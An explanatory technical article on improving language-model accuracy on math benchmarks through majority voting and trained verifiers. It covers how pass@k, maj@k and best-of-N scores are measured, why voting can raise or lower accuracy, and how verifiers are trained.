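# Majority voting, verifiers and single-sample accuracy on language-model math problems

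## What do the methods do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Majority voting and verification are two ways to get more accurate answers from a language model without changing the model. A model that gets a math problem wrong on one attempt often gets it right on another, so both methods run the model several times on the same problem and choose among the results. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. Verification uses a second model to score each solution and returns the highest-scoring one.

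*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), trained such scoring models and introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems to test them on. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), proposed the vote, which needs no second model or extra training.

### One problem and three solutions

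One GSM8K problem concerns a cyclist named Henry, who rides 60 miles with two stops. He stops first after 20 miles, and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? Wang and colleagues print three solutions by PaLM-540B, a Google language model of 2022. In shortened form:

- Solution A: The trip is 60 miles and the first stop comes after 20, so the distance is 60 − 20 = 40 miles.
- Solution B: Taking away the stretch before the first stop and the stretch after the second leaves 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 miles.
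- Solution C: The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45, and 45 − 20 = 25 miles.

The correct answer is 25. Solution A leaves out the last 15 miles. Solutions B and C reach the same number through different steps, and majority voting relies on that kind of agreement.

All three solutions came from the same model but were generated differently. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the model continues from the longer text. Greedy decoding, which gave solution A, always picks the most probable next token. It produces the same solution every time, so running it again does not help. It can also miss the best solution, because picking the most probable token at each step can rule out a better solution early on (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*).

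Solutions B and C came from sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the samples vary. The model gives every token a raw score u, and the token's probability is exp(u/T) divided by the sum of exp(u/T) over all candidate tokens. If there are only two candidates, with raw scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 62% at T = 2 and 81% at T = 0.7. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Cobbe and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7, and Wang and colleagues used the same value with PaLM. A higher temperature makes it more likely that at least one sample takes an approach that works, but it also makes any single sample more likely to go wrong.

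The steps that lead up to each answer are called the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues got PaLM to write these steps by putting eight worked examples before each question. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to write only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% with the steps written out. Two solutions can have different steps and still reach the same answer.

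### Generators, verifiers and reasoning models

The generator is the model that writes candidate solutions. A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution is correct, usually by giving it a score. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier reads the problem and one candidate solution and outputs a probability that the solution is correct.

Verifiers differ in what they learn from and what they produce. An outcome verifier learns only from whether each training solution ended in the right answer. A process verifier learns to score each step, so for solution A it should give a low score to the sentence that takes 40 miles as the distance between the stops. Many papers call these outcome reward models and process reward models. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Xiao and Zhu note that an ordinary language model needs only a suitable instruction to do this.

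In 2021, a generator that wrote a wrong step usually built the rest of its solution on it. Developers now train reasoning models, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In that chain, the model may check a step, find an error and try another approach. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are early examples. A reasoning model can still serve as a generator, and one can sample it many times and take a vote, as with PaLM.

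### Four scores from the same outputs

With several samples per problem, accuracy can be measured in several ways, and papers do not always make clear which one they report. The table below shows an example with three GSM8K problems and five samples for each. The first problem is Henry's ride. The second is to find how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms a day (the answer is 147 kilograms). In the third, Jeff and Brad divide $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the answer is Jeff's share, $80.

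The samples and verifier scores are made up, but the wrong answers 49, 56 and 400 came from Cobbe and colleagues' models. Verifier scores are in brackets, and correct answers are in bold.

| Problem (correct answer) | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Most frequent answer | Answer with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike trip (25) | **25** (0.9) | 40 (0.3) | **25** (0.8) | 45 (0.2) | 35 (0.1) | **25** | **25** |
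| Dog food (147) | 49 (0.4) | 56 (0.3) | **147** (0.8) | 49 (0.5) | 21 (0.2) | 49 | **147** |
| Dollars (80) | 25 (0.6) | 20 (0.7) | 25 (0.5) | **80** (0.4) | 400 (0.1) | 25 | 20 |

**Pass@1** is the accuracy when the model gives one solution per problem. Four of the 15 samples are correct, so a single random sample has a 27% chance of being right. Some researchers instead run greedy decoding once per problem and report that score. The two scores can differ. On the problem about Henry's ride, PaLM's greedy solution was wrong, but both of the printed samples were right.

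**Coverage**, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Here every problem has at least one correct sample among its five, so coverage is 100%. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, point out that coverage is an upper bound for any method that selects among the samples, since a method can't select a correct answer that was never generated. In programming and formal proofs, unit tests and proof checkers can identify a correct solution automatically, so higher coverage leads directly to more solved problems. Word problems have no such check, so a method without the answer key may fail to select the correct sample.

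Estimating coverage for a smaller k takes a little care. To get pass@2 from the table, one could look only at samples 1 and 2, which solve one problem of three. Samples 3 and 4 solve all three. The usual formula removes this dependence on order by averaging over every possible choice of k samples. If n is the number of samples for a problem and c the number of correct ones, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

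averaged over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are wrong. For the bike trip, with two correct samples of five, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For each of the other two problems it is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The average is 50%. The same formula gives 27% at k = 1, which is the pass@1 above, and 70% at k = 3.

**Maj@k** is the accuracy of a majority vote over k samples. The most common answer wins, even without more than half of the votes. In the table, only the bike trip's winning answer is correct, so maj@5 is 33%. That answer, 25 miles, wins with two votes out of five because the three wrong answers all differ. On the dog food problem, two samples give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote. Wang and colleagues call the method self-consistency, and some authors write cons@k for its accuracy.

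Majority voting only works if a program can detect when two answers are the same. For arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is" as the answer. On harder problems, a program may also have to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, or it will split the votes for one answer between two ways of writing it.

**Best-of-N** samples N solutions and returns the one the verifier scores highest. With the scores in the table, it gets the bike trip and dog food problems right but misses the third, where the verifier ranks the correct answer below three wrong ones. Best-of-5 accuracy is therefore 67%. Because every problem in the table has both right and wrong samples, a perfect verifier would reach 100% on the same outputs, and a sufficiently bad one would score zero.

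So the same 15 solutions give 27%, 33%, 67% or 100%. All four scores depend only on final answers, so faulty reasoning that ends in the right number counts as correct. Xiao and Zhu give the example of solving 2x + 4 = 10 by halving 10 to get 5 and then subtracting 2. This gives the correct answer, 3, but the method makes no sense.

### The test problems

GSM8K contains about 8,500 word problems written by people. *SPOT* (2026) gives the split as 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues expected that a bright middle school student could solve all of them.

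MATH is a harder benchmark, with 12,500 high-school competition questions in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. Many researchers use MATH-500, a smaller version that *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes as 500 problems drawn at random from the test questions.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a yearly contest of the Mathematical Association of America. It has two papers of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so exact-match scoring is easy. *USA* (2026) notes that a model is less likely to have seen the problems if its training data ends before the contest. Researchers use other competitions in the same way. *USA* uses a version of the February 2026 HMMT, a student tournament, that has 33 problems because its makers left out those that ask for a proof or a construction.

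Scores on these tests are comparable only if they use the same measure. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, for instance, reports pass@10 on AIME and pass@1 on the other tests, so its AIME scores count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

Current frontier models solve nearly all of GSM8K. *RIMO* (2025) already reported scores above 95% for frontier models on GSM8K, and above 90% for recent proprietary systems on MATH. Such a benchmark is saturated, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define as the top models scoring close to the ceiling, with differences too small to distinguish from noise. Developers have largely stopped reporting GSM8K scores. In the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, found a GSM8K score for only 10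 models, compared with 61 for AIME 2025. The average AIME 2025 score in their data, weighted towards the stronger models, was about 89%, so that benchmark does not leave much room for improvement either.

Models that solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark fall short of a perfect score partly because of mistakes in the answer key. But in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed such mistakes from a number of popular benchmarks and found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems.

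Many of the clearest experiments on voting and verification used GSM8K and generators far weaker than today's. They help explain how the methods work, but they do not show the limits of current models, which are better judged by testing newer generators on harder problems.

Whatever the test, the extra accuracy requires more model calls. A model call is one run of a model on one input, to write or judge a solution. Writing one solution for each of the three problems in the table takes three calls. A majority vote over five samples per problem takes 15. Best-of-5 takes 30, because the verifier also has to read every solution. How much do the additional calls improve accuracy, and can a model learn to reach the same accuracy with one call per problem?

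## Why does a majority vote raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

A majority vote raises accuracy on a problem when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other, and lowers it when some wrong answer is more common. On problems the model is capable of solving, the correct answer is usually the most common, because correct solutions all end in the same answer while mistakes tend to end in different ones. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) gives the intuition that there are many ways to get a question wrong and very few to get it right. Sometimes, though, enough mistakes end in the same wrong answer that it becomes the most common, and drawing more samples then makes it more likely to win the vote.

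### The original experiment

Self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues call the majority vote, has three steps: sample several solutions, extract the final answer from each, and count. If the extracted answers are a₁, …, aₘ, the program returns the answer a that maximizes

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues tried this on Google's UL2, LaMDA and PaLM and on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They took 40 samples per problem, repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. For comparison, they ran greedy decoding once with the same prompt. The scores on GSM8K, in percent, were:

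| Model | One greedy solution | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 78.0 |

Majority voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points with no further training. The best earlier result was 55%, from a trained GPT-3 generator and a verifier of the same size, both smaller than PaLM. Most of the gain came from the first few samples, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten.

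The gain also depends on how the solutions vary. Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times and ran greedy decoding on each version. A vote over those 40 solutions reached only 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for self-consistency with 40 sampled solutions. Voting also made up for errors in the prompt. When the researchers put wrong numbers into the worked examples, LaMDA's greedy accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote with the same faulty prompt reached 23.4%.

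### Would it help to weight the votes?

A plain count treats all samples alike. Since the model computes a probability for every token it writes, one could instead give more weight to the solutions it considers more probable. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities. That product shrinks with every added token, so a long solution gets very little weight whether or not it is correct. To correct for length, one can take the geometric mean over the K tokens of a solution:

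weight = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ | the problem and all earlier tokens) ).

Wang and colleagues compared these rules using PaLM's samples on GSM8K. The plain count scored 74.4%, the length-corrected weights 74.1% and the uncorrected weights 59.9%. The length-corrected weights were nearly equal for all solutions to a problem, so the weighted vote was almost a plain count. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities do not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones well, which helps explain why other researchers trained verifiers.

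Averaging the length-corrected weights for each answer, instead of adding them up, lowered accuracy to 22.1%. An average doesn't depend on how often an answer appears, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears 30 times.

Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced the vote with the single solution that had the highest probability. They used Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 23.8% this way, compared with 26.5% for its greedy solution and 42.0% for a majority vote. Later attempts weighted votes by the model's confidence, but Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found none that beat the plain count.

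### Counting equivalent answers together

A majority vote can pick a wrong answer if the program counting the votes treats two ways of writing the correct answer as different answers. Suppose the correct answer is 1/√3 and the model writes ten solutions. Three end in 1/√3, three in √3/3, which is the same number, and four in 1/2. A program that compares the answers as text picks 1/2, which has four votes, even though six of the ten solutions are correct. This is rarely a problem on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, but answers in MATH can be fractions, roots, intervals or algebraic expressions.

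Lewkowycz and colleagues handled this in two stages. A short program first removed units, currency signs, boxes around answers and the commas in large numbers. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, then subtracted one answer from the other and simplified the result. The answers counted as equal if the result was zero, and as different if the simplification took more than five seconds.

Adding the SymPy check raised the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's majority-vote accuracy on MATH from 42.2% to 43.4%. It also raised single-solution accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. A single solution has no votes to merge, so most of the improvement probably came from recognizing correct answers when comparing them with the answer key. The text clean-up had probably already merged the most common variants of the same answer.

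Newer procedures cover more kinds of answers. The one in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) cleans up the text, compares numbers within a small tolerance, checks tuples and matrices element by element, and uses symbolic algebra for the rest. It first rewrites an equation such as x = y as x − y = 0, so that the form of the equation doesn't matter. To allow for percentages, it also treats x, x/100 and 100x as the same answer, but this would wrongly merge 5 with 500 on a problem where only one of them is right.

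A language model can also merge equivalent answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a prompt for this, which instructs a model to treat 0.75, 3/4, 75% and "three quarters" as one answer and then return the most frequent answer. This method handles answers written in ordinary words, but it requires an additional model call, which can produce errors.

Comparing answers in pairs can produce contradictions, such as when A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a remedy for sets of eight answers, in which a program keeps a match between two answers only if it fits well enough with how both compare to the other six. The program then groups all linked answers and accepts a group as the majority only if it contains at least five of the eight.

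### The vote converges on the most probable answer

For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each possible final answer to a problem has a fixed probability, and sampling a solution draws one answer from that distribution. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, describe the vote as an estimate of this distribution.

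Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, give a short proof that a majority vote converges to the most probable answer as the number of samples grows. Each new sample adds one vote to that answer's margin over any given alternative, takes one away or leaves it unchanged, and on average the margin grows. By the law of large numbers, the chance that the alternative is ahead goes to zero. With a finite number of alternatives, the chance that any of them is ahead also goes to zero.

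The most probable answer can be wrong, so as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on any single problem approaches either 100% or 0%, unless two answers are exactly tied for most probable. As *Slim-SC* (2025) points out, the correct answer only has to be more probable than each individual wrong answer, so its probability can be below one half.

Take two problems that the model solves 40% of the time. On the first, its errors are spread over four wrong answers with a probability of 15% each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 50% and another has 10%. If a random draw settles ties, the vote is correct this often:

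| Problem | 1 sample | 3 samples | 100 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread out (four at 15%) | 40% | 46% | over 99% | 100% |
| Errors concentrated (50% and 10%) | 40% | 39% | about 14% | 0% |

Pass@1 is the same for both problems, so it does not determine the effect of voting. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proves a general version of this for three possible answers. When the probability of a correct answer is anywhere between one third and one half, the vote settles on the correct answer as the number of samples grows if the two wrong answers are equally likely, but on a wrong answer if that answer has all the remaining probability.

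The number of samples a majority vote needs depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. If the correct answer leads by Δ, 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough for it to win with probability at least 1 − δ, according to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025). For a 95% chance of winning, that means 96 samples when the lead is 25 percentage points and about 2,400 when it is 5 points. These figures are conservative, but the number of samples needed does scale with 1/Δ², so half the lead takes about four times as many.

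In practice, accuracy over a whole test levels off much earlier, because many problems have one answer that is clearly the most common. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that majority voting with Minerva reached 97% of its eventual accuracy after 16 samples on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising, because a single rare correct solution can raise coverage but has almost no effect on a vote.

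Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use "modal ceiling" for the accuracy at which majority voting levels off, which equals the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct. They measured it on samples published by Brown and colleagues, up to 10,000 for each GSM8K problem. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a single-sample accuracy of 77% and a modal ceiling of 87%. Its coverage was 100%, so on about one problem in eight the correct answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote. The larger Llama-3-70B had a single-sample accuracy of 93% and a ceiling of 97%.

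The ceiling on voting accuracy would be much lower if the correct answer needed more than half the votes. Bay and Yearick also looked at a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. Voting answered 45% of the problems correctly, although the model solved only 20% of them more than half the time.

Changing the temperature can change the accuracy that a majority vote settles at as samples are added, because it changes the probabilities of the answers. Li and colleagues tested temperatures in steps of 0.1 on math problems. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the vote settled at a higher accuracy, often with the best result near 1.0. The vote also needed more samples to settle at higher temperatures, and a lower temperature worked better with few samples.

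### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Voting helps on some problems in a test set and hurts on others. Accuracy on the two groups changes at different speeds as the number of votes grows, so average accuracy can rise at first and fall later. Chen and colleagues observed this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions in high-school physics and on AVeriTeC, a set of claims to fact-check, where they went from 2 to 1,000 model calls per claim. For one AVeriTeC claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote always got it wrong.

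A small example shows how the two groups combine. Suppose every problem has only two possible answers. The model solves 70% of the problems with probability 0.8 and the other 30% with probability 0.4. An odd number of samples rules out ties, and the accuracy of the vote is then:

| Samples | Easier problems (70% of the test) | Harder problems (30%) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
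| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 73.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% | 76.6% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 74.6% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2.1% | 70.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

After nine samples, the majority vote already gets nearly all the easier problems right, so more samples can raise accuracy only slightly on those problems, but they can still lower it substantially on the harder ones.

Liu gives an exact treatment of voting between two answers. It uses a formula, also found in Chen and colleagues' proofs, for what happens when two more votes are added. Let q be the probability that one sample is correct. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the probability of a correct majority by

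C(2n + 1, n + 1) · [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ · (2q − 1).

Two extra votes can change the outcome only if the count so far is one vote apart. The resulting change in accuracy is proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the chance that a single sample is correct, so extra votes help when q is above one half and hurt when it is below. These changes shrink as more votes are added, and they shrink faster when q(1 − q) is smaller. That product is 0.16 for the easier problems and 0.24 for the harder ones, so the gains on the easier problems fade faster than the losses on the harder ones.

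In the example, going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 0.16 × 0.6, or 9.6 points, on the easier problems and lowers it by 0.24 × 0.2, or 4.8 points, on the harder ones. Weighted by their shares of the test, the gain is 6.7 points and the loss is 1.4, a ratio of 4.7. Each further pair of votes multiplies this ratio by two thirds (0.16/0.24). The ratio is still 1.4 for the fourth pair, which brings the count to nine votes, but it is 0.9 for the fifth, so overall accuracy starts to fall when the count goes from nine to eleven.

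Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of votes in such a two-group test. If a share α of the problems has probability p₁ > ½ and the rest have p₂ < ½, accuracy in the rise-and-fall case peaks at about

K* = 2 · ln[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

Here that gives 9.6, and the nearest odd number is 9.

In this example, even an unlimited number of votes does slightly better than one sample. But in a similar example from Liu, where the model solves the easier problems with probability 0.9, accuracy starts at 75%, peaks at five votes and then falls to 70%. With other mixtures, accuracy dips first and recovers later. In general, the problems with q closest to one half settle last, so they determine whether accuracy finally rises or falls.

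This model allows only two possible answers, so voting lowers accuracy on every problem that the language model solves less than 50% of the time. An open-answer math problem has many possible answers, so voting may well help even if the language model solves it only 40% of the time, as in the case with four scattered errors. A later decline in accuracy is therefore less likely on math tests. Li and colleagues and Bay and Yearick both report math curves that level off without a clear drop.

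### Science questions that voting makes worse

Average accuracy can also hide what happens to individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) studied this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. These are not math problems, and their wrong options are designed to look plausible, which encourages a model to repeat the same mistake. The study used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with no special training for long reasoning.

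Bahuguna took 64 samples per question and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. If the correct answer is not the most common one, the model gives it less than half the time, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. Many losses are much smaller. For example, accuracy can fall by only 5 points on a question the model gets right 5% of the time. When the correct answer is the most common of four options, its probability may be only a little over 25%, so voting can add nearly 75 points. The results fit these limits. Qwen's largest loss was 47 points and its largest gain was 66, while Llama's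 were 46 and 70.

The finding is well supported for these two models. Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 questions, publicly predicted that voting would hurt accuracy on at least a third of the other 151, and then tested them. Voting hurt accuracy on 60.3% of those questions for one model and 65.6% for the other. The Llama result is weaker evidence because that model's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

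High agreement among the samples did not reliably mean that the vote was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the agreed answer was correct 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples were most divided. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that answers with more agreement were more often correct on GSM8K.

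Bahuguna estimates that using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy over a single sample by about 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. A rule that didn't use the key accepted an answer if at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed on it, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. It did no better than voting over 64 every time.

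It is less clear how far this applies to larger models. Reasoning models could be vulnerable too, since Althoubi found that turning on a model's reasoning mode makes its wrong answers match more often.

### How the gain depends on the model

On math, the benefit of voting varies a great deal from model to model. Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, tested 13 open-weight models on GSM8K and MATH-500. They compared one greedy solution with a vote over 16 samples, using the same kind of prompt for both. Seven of the models scored as follows, in percent:

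| Model | GSM8K, one solution | GSM8K, 16 votes | MATH-500, one solution | MATH-500, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.8 | 39.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.2 | 54.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 75.7 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.7 | 87.7 | 26.0 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 92.5 | 46.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 88.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.7 | 91.1 | 46.4 | 53.2 |

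Majority voting tends to add the most points for models of middling accuracy on the test. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B gained about 17 points, while Gemma-2-9B, which already solved nine problems in ten, gained just over one. Llama-2-7B also gained only about one point on the harder MATH-500, because it found the correct answer so rarely that this answer seldom won the vote. Qwen2-7B gained about 3 points on GSM8K and almost 19 on MATH-500, so the same model can benefit a little or a lot depending on the problems.

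Models with similar starting accuracy can gain very different amounts from a majority vote. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B started within 1.4 points of each other, but Gemma gained only 6.8 points, compared with 15.8 for Llama and 18.8 for Qwen. One likely reason is that Gemma's samples more often agreed on the same wrong answer. Another is that they differed less from its greedy solution, so a vote would mostly return the greedy answer.

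## How does a trained verifier pick a solution?

A trained verifier picks a solution by scoring each candidate on its steps as well as its final answer. It can therefore pick an answer that appears only once among 100 samples, whether that answer is right or wrong, which a majority vote would almost never do.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

Cobbe and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-3 models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They built each verifier in three steps:

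1. They fine-tuned a generator on the GSM8K training problems and their written solutions, going through the data twice (two epochs).
2. They sampled 100 solutions from this generator for each training problem and labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. With about 7,500 problems, that makes roughly 750,000 labeled solutions.
3. They trained a verifier, which started as a copy of the generator, to predict these labels. This took one pass through the data.

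At test time, they used best-of-N with 100 solutions per problem.

Nobody has to read the solutions to label them, so the training data is easy to produce. But some labels are misleading, because a solution with faulty reasoning counts as correct if it ends in the right number.

Two epochs is short compared with the 20 that Cobbe and colleagues used when they wanted the best single solution from a generator. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, its accuracy with one guess kept rising, but its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses, peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Training repeatedly on the same solutions made the model overconfident, so its samples became too similar.

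Pass@1 can rise while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, falls. Suppose a generator solves each of two problems 20% of the time. Its pass@1 is 20%, and 100 samples per problem almost certainly include a correct solution to both. After more training, it solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen to 30%, but coverage has fallen to 50%, because the samples for the second problem no longer include a correct solution for a verifier to pick.

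The method also needs enough training problems. Cobbe and colleagues found no benefit from verification with small training sets. They believe the verifier then learns the correct answers to the training problems faster than it learns what correct reasoning looks like.

### A score after every token

The verifier is a language model with two extra parameters, which turn its raw score for one reserved token into a prediction of correctness. It makes this prediction after every token of the solution. During training, the target at every token is 1 if the solution ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. The prediction after the last token is the score for the whole solution.

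It may seem odd to train a model to predict the final result from the first few words. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove what such a model learns. Suppose n training solutions begin with the same partial text and c of them end in the right answer. If the verifier gives that partial text a score of v, its total squared error there is

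c(1 − v)² + (n − c)v²,

which is smallest at v = c/n. The ideal score is therefore the share of solutions that succeed from that point on. In the problem about Henry's bike ride, if eight of ten solutions that start by placing the second stop at mile 45 go on to answer 25, the ideal score after that step is 0.8. Before the first step, the ideal score is simply the generator's pass@1 on the problem. Most partial solutions appear only once in the training data, so in practice the verifier has to generalize from similar ones.

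Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that predicts at every token with one that makes a single prediction at the end. Predicting at every token is harder, and the per-token verifier learned more slowly at first, but it ended up more accurate. The single-prediction verifier soon began to overfit. They suggest that the extra predictions encourage the model to judge the reasoning throughout the solution instead of memorizing answers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit memorization, brought the single-prediction verifier to a similar accuracy.

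The per-token scores also show where a verifier changes its estimate. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, the score starts high and drops as the solution goes wrong. In another, the verifier rejects a correct solution, possibly because the problem mentions both "4 times" and "4 potatoes".

### When more candidates make the result worse

On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one solution per problem. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. But the smaller system wrote and scored 100 solutions for each problem, so the reduction in computation is much smaller than the reduction in parameters.

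Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then started to fall. Adding candidates cannot reduce coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, so the verifier must have been choosing worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find.

Suppose that, on some problem, one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one. The chance of drawing at least one such solution is 10% with 100 samples, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200. Just one makes best-of-N fail, whereas one sample in 1,000 makes practically no difference to a majority vote.

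Cobbe and colleagues combined the verifier with majority voting by taking a vote among only the highest-scoring solutions. A wrong solution with a high score then counts as one vote, and its answer wins only if other high-scoring solutions share it. Accuracy was highest when the vote included the top three to five of 100 samples, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

### Does the size of the generator or the verifier matter more?

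Verification also works with much smaller models. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions as short Python programs. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on this data. It solved 68.2% of the GSM8K test problems with one attempt per problem. When a verifier of the same size chose among 48 candidates, accuracy rose to 81.5%, higher than the 77.4% GPT-3.5 itself scored.

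Liu, Bubeck and colleagues trained the verifier on 48 sampled solutions to each of the original GSM8K training problems. More varied samples helped. Taking them from three stages of the generator's training instead of one raised final accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5%, even though the earlier stages produced worse solutions. A verifier also worked almost as well when it was trained on a different generator's solutions. The 1.3-billion-parameter generator reached 78.1% with a 350-million-parameter verifier trained on a smaller generator's solutions, and 78.3% with a verifier of the same size trained on the 1.3-billion-parameter generator's own solutions.

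The two projects disagree about which of the two models should be larger. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues found the opposite. These are their GSM8K scores, in percent, for each pairing:

| Generator size | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
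| 125M | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

Enlarging the verifier in the smallest generator-verifier pair to 1.3 billion parameters raises accuracy by 7.2 points, to 76.1%, while enlarging the generator to that size instead raises it by only 2.8 points, to 71.7%.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems*, trained generators and verifiers from a small and a large version of Google's PaLM 2 and tested them on 500 MATH problems, with 64 samples per problem. The large generator with the small verifier scored 48.4%, less than the 55.2% from a majority vote over the large generator's samples. The small generator with the large verifier scored 46.0%, more than the 38.8% from a majority vote over the small generator's samples.

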